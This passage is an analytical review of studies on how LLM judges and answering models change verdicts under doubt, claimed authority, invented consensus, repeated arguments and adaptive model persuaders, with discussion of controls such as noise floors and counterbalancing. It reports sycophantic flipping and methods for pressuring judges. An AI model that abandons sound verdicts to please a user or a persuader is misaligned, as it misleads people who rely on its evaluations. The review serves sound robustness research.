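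When Wang and colleagues added an authoritative citation to the wrong answer, GPT-4o's accuracy on one preference dataset rose from 66% to 80%. They suggest that the citation may prompt a model to check the answers more carefully. In a later test by Lukassen and colleagues, GPT-4o improved by a similar amount when the citation was on the worse answer, but got worse when it was on the better one. Careful checking should have helped in both cases. A bias against answers with citations explains both studies' results. That bias depends on the task, however. On the ten-option questions, false authority lowered the models' average accuracy by 11 to 17 points, so there they tended to follow it.

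### Disagreement after the verdict

Zhao and colleagues challenge a judge after it gives its baseline verdict. Three of their six levels of challenge are relevant to conformity: doubt (L1), a claimed expert (L3) and a claimed consensus of three reviewers (L4), although L3 and L4 also supply arguments. The table shows the flip rates after one challenge and after ten.

| Challenge | Binary, first turn | Binary, tenth turn | Likert, first turn | Likert, tenth turn |
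|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1, doubt | 14.0% | 26.7% | 0.5% | 12.3% |
| L3, expert with an argument | 21.5% | 26.0% | 6.2% | 12.7% |
| L4, three reviewers with arguments | 32.3% | 43.5% | 22.0% | 39.6% |

L4 is the strongest challenge on the first turn. Zhao and colleagues report retention of about 73% after that turn, and describe L1, L2 (a user's counterargument) and L3 as clustering near 80%. The 80% seems to be the final retention for those three levels. Averaged across the two scales in the table, first-turn retention is 93% for L1 and 86% for L3, and both fall to about 81% by the tenth turn. The first-turn gap between L4 and the other levels is therefore wider than the difference between 73% and 80%.

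Expressing doubt once had almost no effect on Likert scores, perhaps because doubt doesn't indicate which way the score should move and a one-point change does not count as a flip. Repetition made doubt much more effective. By the end of the longer exchanges, it had flipped more verdicts than the expert on all eight safety and toxicity tasks (33.4% against 21.2% on the binary version of AEGIS). This may be because an argument gives the judge something specific to rebut and "Are you sure?" does not, but nobody has tested that explanation here. The expert flipped at least as many verdicts as doubt on the political and authorship tasks, and far more on the binary hedging task (39.1% against 11.9%).

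The expert's credentials seem to add little. L2 and L3 use the same pool of arguments and differ mainly in whether a user or an expert presents them. Across the 14 tasks, L3 flipped an average of 3.4 percentage points more verdicts than L2. The difference ranged from −2.9 points on the binary version of MAGE, the authorship task, to +12.0 on its Likert version. This comparison does not show how many verdicts an expert's opinion would flip without arguments.

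### Is it the consensus or the arguments?

L4 flipped more verdicts than L3 on all 14 tasks. The gap was very large on some Likert tasks. On AEGIS, for example, L3 flipped 4.6% of verdicts and L4 flipped 48.2%. L4 adds a claim of agreement, but it also gives the judge three arguments instead of one. Three different models wrote them, which makes it more likely that at least one identifies a real weakness in the verdict. L4's flip rate alone therefore cannot show how much the claim of agreement contributed.

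To separate the two, a tester would need two more versions of the prompt. One would present the same three arguments without attributing them to any reviewer. The other would include a statement that three independent reviewers reached the opposite verdict, without any analysis. With L4 and a neutral request to reconsider, the test would have four conditions.

| | No arguments | The same three arguments |
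|---|---|---|
| **No claimed reviewers** | Neutral request | Arguments alone |
| **Three reviewers agree** | Claim alone | L4 |

Suppose 5% of verdicts flip after the neutral request, 12% after the claim alone, 20% after the arguments alone and 30% after L4. The claim then adds 7 percentage points without the arguments and 10 with them, while the arguments add 15 without the claim and 18 with it. Most of L4's effect would then come from the arguments, despite its name.

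Zhao and colleagues have a fallback prompt that is close to one part of this design. It quotes one reviewer's argument and says that the other two agreed for similar reasons. Comparing it with L3 would keep the number of arguments at one and change mainly who supports the argument.

Some of L4's flips may also reflect real uncertainty about the item. Several people had labelled each text in WildGuard. On the binary task, L4's invented consensus flipped 26.6% of verdicts where the labellers had all agreed and 37.0% where one had dissented.

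### When the others disagree among themselves

The reviewers at L4 always agree with each other. Guerra, Qu and Hu (2026), in *The Judge is Part of the Experiment*, also tested divided groups, and they studied models both as answerers and as judges. A model answered a question in a few sentences, then saw the responses of six invented people and answered again. The six were all correct, all gave the same wrong answer, or split evenly. Judges then rated the revised answer from 1 to 5, once without seeing the six responses and once with them.

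The answering models followed the group, especially when it was wrong. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, Guerra and colleagues used a classifier to estimate how strongly each answer supported the chosen false claim. The estimate averaged 14.2% with no group, 9.0% after a group that answered correctly and 32.6% after one that answered wrongly. When half the group was right and half was wrong, the average fell between the last two figures.

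The results for judging are harder to interpret because seeing the group changed the ratings of identical answers in different directions depending on the model. Mistral-7B gave higher ratings when the group was correct and lower ones when it was wrong. Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3.1-8B, GPT-4o and GPT-5.4-mini did the reverse, and Qwen2.5-7B's ratings barely changed on TruthfulQA.

None of these patterns is enough to show conformity. A conforming judge would favour answers that agree with the group, but the statistical model of Guerra and colleagues does not include whether an answer agrees. When a judge raises an answer's rating after seeing a group that is wrong, it could be trusting the group if the answer repeats the group's claim, or recognising how much better the answer is if it does not. The model also assumes that a divided group has no effect on a judge's rating, so it cannot show how a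 judge responds when the group is no longer unanimous.

In half of the trials, one of the six people had a title such as "team leader" or "research director". The answering models' revised answers scored 0.03 to 0.04 points lower on the five-point scale when the group included such a title. Attributing the same repeated text to named people lowered scores more, by 0.07 to 0.15 points. The judges did not see the group in these comparisons, so the lower scores reflect changes in the answers and are not evidence that judges defer to titles.

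### Does it matter who the others are?

Soffer and colleagues tested models only as answerers, not as judges. They gave 12 open models questions with one correct answer, including a text version of Asch's line test, and showed them the answers of seven other participants, who all chose the same wrong option. They counted a model as conforming only when it switched from the answer it gave alone to the group's option, so their measure is narrower than a flip rate.

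With no information about who the others were, the models conformed to a wrong majority in 13.3% of trials on average. Llama-3.2-3B raised that average by conforming in 40.8%, while no other model exceeded 16.9%. The researchers then told each model that the others belonged to its own group or to a different one. The groups were blue and green teams, AI systems and humans, or different families of language model. Conformity averaged 16.7% when the wrong majority belonged to the model's own group and 7.6% when it belonged to the other. Even arbitrary colour labels had an effect, with models conforming in only 4.2% of trials when the wrong majority came from the other colour. Human majorities were an exception, at 11.8%, which is not reliably different from the rate with no labels.

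People react to group membership in the same direction but much more strongly. Soffer and colleagues cite a 1990 experiment in which conformity was 32% without group labels, 58% when the majority came from the participant's own group and 8% when it came from another group.

Models differ from people in how they respond to an ally. The table shows what happened when one additional participant gave the correct answer.

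| Wrong majority | No ally | Ally from the majority's group | Ally from the opposing group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's own group | 16.7% | 16.4% | 21.4% |
| Other group | 7.6% | 8.3% | 5.2% |

A single ally nearly eliminated conformity in Asch's experiment, but for these models an ally from the majority's own group made no clear difference. An outsider who correctly contradicted the model's own group increased conformity, possibly because the division into groups is more noticeable when both groups appear in the same prompt.

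Asking the models to reason before answering halved conformity to an unlabelled majority, from 13.3% to 6.7%, and removed most of the differences between groups. Writing an explanation may have had a similar effect on Qwen3.8-27B, which explained its verdicts and gave way to the claimed majority far less often than Perplexity Decider and Clef, which write no explanation. Because these are different judges, a direct test would ask the same LLM judge for a bare verdict in one run and for an explanation followed by a verdict in another, with the majority claim present in both.

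## Can judges be argued out of a verdict?

A persuasion test gives the judge a reason for the opposite verdict, so the judge has something new to assess, unlike when it hears only that somebody disagrees. Testers can send one argument written in advance, repeat their challenges over several turns, or have another language model write each new message in response to the judge's replies. *Jagged Judges* uses all three designs. In each, the argument supports the verdict the judge did not give, whether or not the judge was right, so a flip is not necessarily an error.

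### One prepared argument

L2, the user's counterargument, is the simplest design. One such message flipped 19.4% of verdicts on binary scales and 5.8% on Likert scales.

The argument may not have caused all of these flips. Plain doubt flipped fewer verdicts on the first turn, but after ten turns its flip rate was two to three points higher than the argument's on both scales. Giving a reason seems to make a challenge work sooner without making it more effective in the end.

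*Who Flips?* challenges only correct answers and comes closer to isolating the effect of the argument, but it tests question-answering models, not judges. Seven models answered 2,052 questions from MMLU, a benchmark covering 57 subjects. Each model also wrote arguments for the wrong options and was later shown them in a new conversation, with no author named.

The flip rate ranged from 17.5% for Qwen3.5-35B to 97.3% for Llama 3.1 8B, with GPT-5.1 at 23.4%. Longer arguments were hardly more effective on average, as one-sentence arguments flipped 48.4% of answers and ten-sentence arguments flipped 50.2%. However, the two smaller Qwen models flipped about ten percentage points more often with the longer arguments.

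The subject made a much larger difference. Models abandoned 20.9% of their correct answers in elementary mathematics and 80.8% in moral disputes. The researchers suggest that a model can check a calculation, while questions of interpretation leave room for a plausible opposing argument. Most judging tasks are closer to questions of interpretation. In *Jagged Judges*, L2 was most effective on the binary version of MAGE, where the judge can rely only on the style of a passage. It flipped 44.3% of those verdicts after ten turns, compared with 13.9% on the binary version of HH-RLHF.

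### The same argument as a reply or side by side

An L2 argument reaches the judge as a user's reply to its verdict. Kim and Khashabi (2025), in *Challenging the Evaluator*, measured how much this framing matters by presenting the same argument in two ways. Eight models answered multiple-choice questions from five datasets. Kim and Khashabi paired each answer with a conflicting one from another model, including that model's full reasoning, and aimed for the first answer to be correct in about half the pairs.

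In one version, the model answered a question and then received the opposing reasoning as a follow-up message. In the other, the same model acted as a pairwise judge, receiving both answers in a single request and choosing which was more accurate.

On average, the models adopted the opposing answer in 56.1% of cases when it came as a reply and 43.6% when the answers appeared side by side. Seven of the eight models adopted it more often as a reply, though the overall difference for DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4.1 mini was too small to rule out chance. Llama 3.3 70B had the largest gap, with 86.0% for the reply and 56.5% side by side. GPT-4o mini was the exception, with 37.6% for the reply and 46.1% side by side.

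The wording of the reply had an even larger effect. The model switched in 24.1% of cases when a message gave only the opposing answer and asked the model to weigh it against its earlier analysis, but in 84.5% when the message asserted what the answer should be. Neither message gave a reason, yet the bare assertion changed the model's answer more often than a full argument in a neutral tone did.

The quality of the reasoning still seems to have had some effect. Kim and Khashabi had Gemini 2.5 Flash score both sides' reasoning in 319 of the full-argument cases, using a 25-point scale. On average, the opposing reasoning scored 0.89 points higher when the tested model switched its answer, and the model's own reasoning scored 2.58 points higher when it kept its answer.

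Some flips at L2 are therefore probably reassessments, and others are probably deference to a user. Zhao and colleagues could estimate the split with a test they already run, the argument swap, which gives the judge both sides' arguments in one request. They report only how often reversing the arguments' order changes the verdict. They could also report how often the verdict differs from the baseline when the judge sees both arguments, and compare that with the flip rate at L2.

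### One argument in a legal case

For some models, an argument is less effective when it comes as a reply. Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, had models decide 15 appeal cases from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland. The real judges had disagreed in every case, so there was no agreed correct outcome. The models were acting as judges, though they decided which party should win rather than grading a text.

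The researchers tested 20 configurations, many of them the same model with different amounts of reasoning. Each configuration first decided a case from the facts and the legal question alone. It then received an argument by GPT-5.1 for the party it had ruled against, either in a new request that did not mention the first decision or as a reply to that decision. The table shows the share of decisions that six of the configurations changed.

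| Judge | Argument in a new request | Argument as a reply |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1, low reasoning | 19% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, larger reasoning budget | 7% | 10% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, larger reasoning budget | 11% | 55% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, no extended reasoning | 29% | 88% |
| DeepSeek-reasoner | 74% | 46% |
| Qwen3-32B, with reasoning | 93% | 69% |

Suttle and Lillis expected a model to change fewer decisions once it could see its own decision. GPT-5.1, both DeepSeek configurations and both versions of Qwen3-32B did so, but the Claude models changed more. Run-to-run variation cannot explain the increase for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which reached its usual outcome in 97% of requests without arguments. Suttle and Lillis attribute the increase to sycophancy, a tendency to agree with the user. Of the 20 configurations, ten changed more decisions after a reply, nine changed fewer and one changed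 the same number.

These results do not contradict those of Kim and Khashabi, because the two studies compared replies with different alternatives. Kim and Khashabi's side-by-side version gave the model reasoning for both answers. The legal experiment's new request gave it an argument for only one party, which may be why Qwen3-32B changed 93% of its decisions.

### When both sides argue

In the main experiment of Suttle and Lillis, the judge heard both parties. Four models of differing skill served as advocates, and each judge compared two arguments written by different advocates, one for each party. The researchers assigned the advocates to the parties at random. If the arguments made no difference, each advocate should have won about half its cases. The measure of persuadability is the distance from an even split:

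$$p=\frac{|m_1-m_2|}{2n}$$

Here *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the numbers of cases the two advocates won, and *n* is the total. If one advocate wins 70 cases out of 100 and the other 30, then *p* is 40/200, or 0.2.

Across all pairs of advocates, the more successful one won an average of 58% to 70% of cases, depending on the judge. In the most unequal pair, it won 63% to just over 90%.

A low value of *p* can mean that a judge keeps to its own view of a case or that it cannot tell which argument is stronger. GPT-5-nano with minimal reasoning had the lowest average, but reversing the order of the parties and their arguments changed 58% of its decisions, and a one-sided argument changed about 80%. It probably could not tell which argument was stronger, so neither advocate gained an advantage. Gemini's Pro model also had a fairly low value, but reversing the order changed only 11% of its decisions, and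 a one-sided argument changed at most 11%. It seems to have had a view of the case and kept to it.

It is also unclear whether the winning arguments were better. Suttle and Lillis asked two law graduates which of two arguments for the same party was more likely to persuade a judge. The graduates agreed on only 100 of 180 pairs. Both rated GPT-5.1's arguments highest, as the LLM judges did, but neither ranked GPT-4o's last, although the LLM judges consistently did.

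### Ten turns of challenge

The ten-turn exchanges used by Zhao and colleagues can show whether a judge that keeps its verdict at first will change it later, which a single argument cannot show. The table gives the flip rates at L2, L5 and L6.

| Challenge | Binary, first turn | Binary, tenth turn | Likert, first turn | Likert, tenth turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L2, same counterargument repeated | 19.4% | 24.0% | 5.8% | 10.0% |
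| L5, rotation of four challenges | 21.7% | 37.1% | 8.5% | 23.7% |
| L6, adaptive persuader | 30.5% | 54.5% | 10.2% | 44.5% |

Scripted arguments have most of their effect early. Averaged over the two scales, retention under L2 was 87% after the first turn and 83% after the tenth, and the consensus curve levels off around the fourth turn. Under L6, retention was about 80% after the first turn and kept falling, to about 50% by the tenth.

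Zhao and colleagues' claim that binary verdicts flip on the first turn or never is a fair summary of L2, but under L6 the binary flip rate rose by 24 points after the first turn.

### Why rotating the challenges works less well

L5 includes the consensus challenge, L4, yet it flipped fewer verdicts than L4 alone on 13 of the 14 tasks. The exception was the binary version of AEGIS, where L5 flipped 31.9% and L4 flipped 30.7%. On the tenth turn, L5 was behind L4 by 6 points on binary scales and 16 on Likert scales. Zhao and colleagues conclude that opening with a strong claim of consensus and repeating it is more persuasive than mixing it with weaker challenges.

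Dilution explains L5's first-turn flip rate almost exactly. If the four challenges are equally likely to come first, that rate should be the average of their separate first-turn rates. The average is 21.8% on binary scales and 8.6% on Likert scales, and the observed rates were 21.7% and 8.5%.

By the tenth turn, however, a judge that has gone through the full rotation has met the consensus challenge two or three times, and repeating L4 adds little after the fourth turn. The order may matter, because a judge that has already defended its verdict against a weaker challenge might be harder to move. Some judges may also flip and then flip back, because once the consensus challenge has changed a verdict, a later "Are you sure?" applies to the new one. The transcripts record the judge's position after every challenge, so they could show which of these happened more often.

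### A persuader that reads the replies

L6 uses three models, a judge, a persuader and an observer. The judge gives its baseline verdict and explains it. The persuader sees the judge's instructions, the item and the conversation so far, and writes the next user message, arguing for the other verdict. The judge replies without being given any sign that another model is writing to it. The observer, GPT-5, reads the reply and records the judge's current verdict. The conversation runs for up to ten turns, but the observer can end it early, for example if the judge refuses to go on.

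The persuader can respond to the reason the judge has just given, whereas a prepared argument may miss the judge's actual reason for its verdict. This probably helps explain why L6 still flips verdicts after the scripted arguments have stopped working. But the persuader can also apply pressure unrelated to the item's merits, so the L6 flip rate does not measure how readily a judge accepts good arguments.

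The result also depends on the observer reading each reply correctly. A person labelled the judge's turns in 100 transcripts to check this. Zhao and colleagues report high agreement between the person and the observer but give no figure. They note that the task is easy because judges usually restate their verdict. Mistakes are more likely when a judge concedes part of an objection without saying whether its verdict has changed. GPT-5, the observer, is also one of the nine judges, so in some trials it interprets its own replies.

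### What the headline range counts

*Jagged Judges* reports in its abstract that judges flipped 62% to 91% of their verdicts when facing an adversarial persuader, well above the tenth-turn rates of 54.5% and 44.5%. Each end of that range is an average over all nine judges on one task, not the rate for a single judge. The low end is the Likert version of ToxiGen, and the high end is the Likert version of MAGE.

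The larger difference comes from how the study combines the three persuaders. Each item goes through L6 three times, once with each persuader. One appendix describes the L6 rate as the share of items on which at least one persuader succeeds, while another describes a measurement as an average across the three. In this invented example, three persuaders each try to change the same ten verdicts.

| Persuader | Verdicts flipped | Flip rate |
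|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 50% |
| B | 1, 2, 3, 4, 6 | 50% |
| C | 1, 2, 3, 7, 8 | 50% |
| Average of the three | | 50% |
| At least one succeeds | 1 to 8 | 80% |

No persuader flips more than half the verdicts, but only two of the ten survive all three. The combined rate depends on the overlap. It would be 50% if all three flipped the same five verdicts and could reach 100% if they overlapped as little as possible. If persuaders with success rates *q*₁, *q*₂ and *q*₃ succeeded independently of one another, it would be

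$$1-(1-q_1)(1-q_2)(1-q_3)$$

which is 87.5% when each rate is 50%.

The published figures suggest that Zhao and colleagues used both methods, in different tables. On binary scales, the average flip rate across the six datasets matches the tenth-turn table to one decimal place at L1 to L5. At L6, the average is 72.3%, but the tenth-turn table gives 54.5%. The headline range therefore seems to count success by any persuader, while the tenth-turn table seems to average across persuaders. On Likert scales, the L6 figures are 75.4% and 44.5%, but gaps of two to six points at the other levels suggest that something else also differs there.

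The adaptive persuader's measured advantage depends on whether results are averaged across the three persuaders or combined. On average, a single persuader flipped 11 percentage points more verdicts than the repeated consensus challenge on binary scales and 5 points more on Likert scales. Counting a flip by any of the three raises the advantage to 29 and 33 points, respectively, but gives the persuaders up to thirty turns in total, compared with ten for the consensus challenge. The average is therefore fairer for comparing L6 with the other levels. The combined rate is more relevant to a moderation appeal that someone can resubmit with a different model's help.

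In *Who Flips?*, the researchers selected the argument that had flipped the most models for each question, which raised the average flip rate from 50.2% to 61.5%. Qwen3.5-9B had the largest increase, from 45.8% to 69.4%. Each model still faced only one argument per question, but the selection used the same models' earlier responses, so part of the increase comes from choosing arguments already known to work on them. A new model might show a smaller increase.

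### Can a model persuade itself?

The three persuaders at L6 are also judges, so each sometimes argues against itself. The table gives their flip rates. The final column, calculated for this report, weights each group by its number of judges.

| Persuader | Against itself | Against the same company's other models | Against other companies' models | All nine judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 69% | 72% | 62% | 65% |
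| Claude Opus 4.6 | 70% | 62% | 47% | 51% |
| Grok-4.1 Reasoning | 19% | 55% | 36% | 36% |

The last column averages 51%, close to the tenth-turn table's 49.5% across both scales. This is further evidence that the tenth-turn table averages the persuaders. If the three persuaders had succeeded independently, about 89% of verdicts would have been flipped by at least one of them. The actual figure is about 73%, so they often succeeded on the same verdicts, as one would expect if verdicts from some judges and on some items are easier to flip.

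As a persuader, Claude Opus 4.6 was most successful when it was also the judge. Zhao and colleagues suggest that it may exploit implicit knowledge of its own reasoning. Their comparison cannot show this, because it changes the judge while keeping the persuader the same, and some judges are easier to persuade than others. Averaged over all six levels and 14 tasks, Opus kept only 51% of its verdicts as a judge, compared with 81% for Grok-4.1 Reasoning, so almost any persuader should do better against Opus than against Grok.

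The same problem affects the most striking result, on the binary hedging task, where Opus's challenges flipped 99.5% of its own verdicts and 42.6% of the other judges'. Across the six levels, Opus kept only 18.5% of its verdicts on that task, so it gave way to most challenges there, whoever wrote them.

A better test would keep the judge the same and change the persuader, for example by having Opus and GPT-5.4 each try to persuade an Opus judge. *Who Flips?* makes this kind of comparison for models answering questions. On average, a model's own arguments flipped 50.2% of its answers, and other models' arguments flipped 48.6%. The direction varied by model: Qwen3.5-4B flipped more often under its own arguments (71.9% vs. 61.7%), while Llama 3.3 70B flipped less often (79.3% vs. 83.3%).

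Differences between the challenged models accounted for 76.7% of the variation in flip rates, and differences between the models that wrote the arguments accounted for only 12.0%. If judges behave similarly, most of the apparent self-persuasion in *Jagged Judges* comes from some judges changing their verdicts more easily than others.

Telling a model that it had written the argument had a more consistent effect. With this label added to the same arguments, all seven models flipped more often, by 7.1 points on average. The increase was 18.7 points for Qwen3.5-4B but only 0.5 for Llama 3.1 8B, which already flipped almost every time. The judges at L6 are never told who wrote the messages, so such a label cannot explain how often Opus persuaded itself.

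## Which controls separate the effect of pressure from noise and wording?

A judge that changes its verdict after a challenge might also have changed it if someone had simply repeated the request. The excess flip rate of Lukassen and colleagues therefore subtracts the noise floor, which is the flip rate under plain repetition. If CR is the share of verdicts kept on repetition and RR the share kept after the change being tested, it is

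$$E=(1-RR)-(1-CR)=CR-RR$$

Two judges in their majority test had the same flip rate but very different excess flip rates.

| Judge | Flips when the prompt is repeated | Flips with the majority claim | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 9% | 12% | 3 points |
| Clef Flash, a typed decision model | 0% | 12% | 12 points |

Clef Flash never changed a verdict on repetition, so the majority claim probably caused all its flips. Haiku would have changed about three quarters as many verdicts without the claim. The median typed decision model looks steadier than the median LLM judge of 2026 in eight of eleven tests when measured by retention alone, but in only three when measured by excess.

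The same subtraction is possible for *Jagged Judges*. Averaged over L1 to L4, the first challenge flipped 32% of GPT-5's verdicts and 7% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's. Their repetition rates were 4.6% and 6.1%, which leaves an excess of about 27 points for GPT-5 and 1 for Gemini. If the repetition rate counts every item that changed at least once in ten trials, the rate to subtract would be lower, and Gemini's excess could be as high as 6 points.

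### When is an excess more than chance?

An excess of three points could be due to chance, so Lukassen and colleagues use a permutation test within each item. In the majority test, a judge answers each question once for the baseline, once more for the repetition, and four times with claimed majorities of 60% to 90%. If the claim has no effect, the five later answers are interchangeable. The researchers pick one of the five at random to count as the repetition, treat the other four as responses to the claim, and recalculate the excess over all questions. They repeat this 10,000 times. The p-value is roughly the share of these shuffles in which the excess, in either direction, is at least as large as the observed one.

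Suppose a judge chooses answer A at baseline and on repetition, but B all four times it sees the claim. This question contributes an excess of 1, since every claim and no repetition changed the verdict. After shuffling, there is a four in five chance that one of the B verdicts is treated as the repetition, in which case the question contributes 3/4 − 1, or −0.25. The average over the five possible choices of repetition is zero, as expected if the claim has no effect. One such question is weak evidence of an effect, but a few dozen would be hard to explain by chance.

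Shuffling answers only within each question keeps close calls separate from easy ones. Judges change their answers to some questions under almost any change and never change them on others, and mixing answers across questions would obscure that difference.

With hundreds of questions, even a tiny effect can pass this test, so Lukassen and colleagues also require the whole confidence interval to exceed five flips per 100. They acknowledge that this margin is a judgement call and report that using two or ten instead barely changes the order of the tests.

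The rule makes it hard to find a bias in a noisy judge. Solar Decide, a typed decision model, changed almost one in ten of its verdicts when the questions used for the majority test were repeated. It had the fewest confirmed biases of the eight typed models, but its intervals were so wide that seven of its twelve tests were inconclusive. Failing to find a bias in such a judge is much weaker evidence of little or no bias than a narrow interval near zero.

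### Why the excess can be too small

When a judge chooses between two verdicts, noise can undo a flip as well as cause one, so subtracting the flips seen on repetition can understate a cue's effect. In an example from Lukassen and colleagues, a cue alone would change 20 of 100 verdicts and chance alone would change 10. When both act, chance reverses about 2 of the 20 changes and flips about 8 of the other 80 verdicts, so the tester sees 26 changed verdicts. Subtracting the 10 that change on repetition without the cue gives an effect of 16 instead of 20.

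If the cue changes a share *q* of verdicts and chance independently changes a share *r*, then

$$E=q(1-r)+(1-q)r-r=q(1-2r)$$

Dividing the excess by 1 − 2*r* would recover *q*. For Haiku under the majority claim, this would raise the estimate from 3 points to about 3.7. Lukassen and colleagues decided against the correction because it assumes that chance and the cue act independently, when both probably act on close calls. Dividing also magnifies the random error of the least consistent judges. Lukassen and colleagues prefer a measure that may miss a small effect but never overstates one.

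They state that this guarantee holds only if chance changes verdicts as often on the altered prompt as on a repetition. This is plausible when the only difference is one added sentence, but less certain when a challenge follows the verdict, because the conversation then includes the judge's earlier answer, which may make the judge more or less likely to repeat it. The noise floor for such a test therefore needs to be measured in the same kind of conversation.

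### Neutral messages

Repeated runs also can't show how much adding any text at all changes a judgment. Lukassen and colleagues tested whether judges treat an answer differently when a note says that the assistant belongs to a group such as refugees or women. As a control, they used a note saying that the assistant was a software engineer. Among the typed decision models, the median excess was 3 to 4 points for both kinds of note. Without the control, this excess could have been mistaken for prejudice against the groups.

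The software engineer note is also a useful comparison for the majority claim, although Lukassen and colleagues do not use it that way. Haiku changed 9% of its verdicts on repetition, 11% with the note and 12% with the claim, so most of the claim's small excess over repetition may be a reaction to an extra sentence. The rates for Qwen3.8-27B were 9%, 8% and 15%, which suggests that the claim's content matters for that model.

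For a challenge after the verdict, the equivalent control is a follow-up request to look again that neither expresses doubt nor favours an answer. *Jagged Judges* describes no such condition. Even its mildest message, the doubt at L1, suggests that something is wrong. Its mechanical tests start a new request each time, so they do not measure the effect of a second turn on its own.

### Does the challenge always oppose the judge?

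Dutta and Moharir included both repetition and a neutral follow-up as controls. They took 100 prompts from the chatbot benchmarks MT-Bench and AlpacaEval. Each prompt had two answers from models such as GPT-4 and Vicuna-13B. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini each judged every prompt, choosing the better answer at temperature 0, which gave 200 baseline verdicts. The researchers then asked for each verdict again under several conditions.

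| Condition after the baseline verdict | Verdicts changed |
|---|---|
| Same prompt repeated | 1% |
| Neutral follow-up | 0% |
| Challenge always favours the answer the judge rejected | 49% |
| Challenge favours an answer assigned independently of the verdict | 19.4% |

The two challenge rows combine messages based on doubt, authority and evidence. Authority messages flipped verdicts most often, at a rate of 74% when the challenge always opposed the verdict and 31.7% when it did not always oppose it. The controls changed only two verdicts in total, so noise explains almost none of these changes.

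When a challenge always favours the rejected answer, every flip goes to the answer it favours, so the tester cannot tell whether the judge followed the suggestion or reversed itself because someone objected. The tester can separate the two by choosing which answer to favour independently of the verdict, which Dutta and Moharir call counterbalancing. About half of the challenges then support the verdict the judge has already given. Three invented judges show the difference.

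| Invented judge | Flips when always opposed | Flips when counterbalanced | Net movement towards the favoured answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always adopts the favoured answer | 100% | 50% | +50 points |
| Reverses itself whenever challenged | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| Ignores every challenge | 0% | 0% | 0 |

Dutta and Moharir measure net movement as the share of verdicts that match the tester's chosen answer after the challenge, minus the share that match it after a neutral follow-up. The shares were 49.4% and 51.3%, a reported difference of −1.8 points after rounding. The challenges changed the judges' verdicts but, on balance, did not move them towards the chosen answer.

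If the neutral follow-up left every verdict unchanged in this run too, these figures imply that the judges flipped roughly 18% of the verdicts in the half that the challenges opposed and 21% in the half they supported. It is strange that a judge would abandon an answer because someone argued for it, but a message can imply disagreement while favouring the judge's own choice, and the judge may be responding to the disagreement.

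In the run where challenges always opposed the judge, 49% of opposed verdicts flipped, compared with an estimate of only about 18% in the counterbalanced run. These rates should have been similar if the runs had differed only in how the favoured answer was assigned, so something else probably changed, such as the wording or the sample. The judges' agreement with human preferences also differed before any challenge, at 67% in one run and 63.7% in the other. The drop from 49% to 19.4% therefore doesn't isolate the effect of counterbalancing.

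The practical damage was also smaller in the counterbalanced run. The authority challenge lowered agreement with human preferences by 3.3 points, compared with 19.8 points when it always opposed the judge. When Dutta and Moharir used the judges' verdicts to rank the models that wrote the answers, challenges that always opposed the judge changed the positions of six of eight entries, while the pooled counterbalanced challenges left all six named models in place.

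Someone who appeals a moderation decision always opposes it, so constant opposition is the realistic test of whether a verdict can be overturned. Showing that a user can steer the judge to any answer they like requires counterbalancing. L2 to L4 in *Jagged Judges* also use constant opposition, so their flip rates measure how easily verdicts can be overturned.

In a further experiment, Dutta and Moharir applied three challenges in sequence. After the doubt message, 10.2% of verdicts differed from the baseline. The share rose to 39.0% after the authority message, then fell to 18.6% after the evidence-based one. Some judges evidently returned to their original verdict. But the order was always the same, so the fall could be due to either the evidence or its being the third challenge. L5 in *Jagged Judges* avoids this problem by shuffling its challenges.

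### A single score for robustness

Dutta and Moharir combine their two measures into an Evaluation Robustness Score:

$$ERS=1-(\alpha\,PS+\beta\,DS)$$

Here *PS* is the flip rate under challenge and *DS* is the net movement towards the favoured answer, with negative values set to zero. The weights *α* and *β* add to 1, and the main results use 0.5 for each. The judges scored 0.51 when the challenges always opposed them and 0.903 in the counterbalanced run.

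The score of 0.51 gives no information beyond the flip rate. Under constant opposition, every flip counts as movement towards the favoured answer, so the flip rate (*PS*) and net movement (*DS*) are both 0.49 and the score equals the retention rate. In the counterbalanced run, *DS* is zero, so the score depends heavily on the weights. It would be 0.806 with all the weight on *PS* and 1 with all the weight on *DS*.

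Equal weights also produce odd comparisons. In the counterbalanced design, the invented judge that always adopts the favoured answer and the one that reverses itself whenever challenged both score 0.5. A useless judge that tosses a coin after every challenge would score 0.75, because it would flip half its verdicts with no net movement. Reporting the flip rate and the net movement separately is better.

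These percentages may not apply to current judges, since both models date from 2024. In the tests by Lukassen and colleagues, swapping the two answers produced 21 excess flips per 100 for GPT-4o but at most 6 for the LLM judges of 2026. Nobody has shown a similar improvement for challenges after the verdict, but the 49% should be remeasured before anyone applies it to a newer model.

### Does the message name an answer?

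Two challenges can differ in more ways than the tester intends. The SycEval benchmark (Fanous et al., 2025) measures how often models change their answers when a user objects. It presents some objections after the model has answered and others together with the question. On maths questions, models gave way in 61.75% of cases when the objection came with the question and 56.52% when it came after the answer. SycEval attributes this gap to timing.

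Gupta, Jindal and colleagues (2026) found in *Are You Sure You're Sure?* that SycEval's objections before and after the answer also differ in whether they name an alternative. SycEval has four strengths of objection, which successively add a claim of expertise, a justification and a citation. At the two weakest strengths, an objection after the answer only tells the model that it is wrong. An objection before the answer also names an alternative, because there is nothing yet to object to. Comparing the two at these strengths therefore cannot separate the effect of timing from the effect of naming an alternative.

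The researchers added the missing condition, in which the tester objects after the model answers and names an alternative. They tested three small open models on multiple-choice questions and two of them on SycEval's open-ended questions, sampling 20 responses per question in each condition. The table gives the change, in percentage points, in the follow rate, which is the share of responses that match the answer the tester is promoting.

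| Model and question format | Effect of naming an answer | Effect of objecting before the answer, with naming held constant |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, multiple choice | +45.7 | −14.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, multiple choice | +48.9 | −33.1 |
| Qwen3-4B, multiple choice | +14.1 | +20.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, open-ended | +26.8 | −14.4 |
| Qwen3-4B, open-ended | +15.1 | +5.7 (not significant) |

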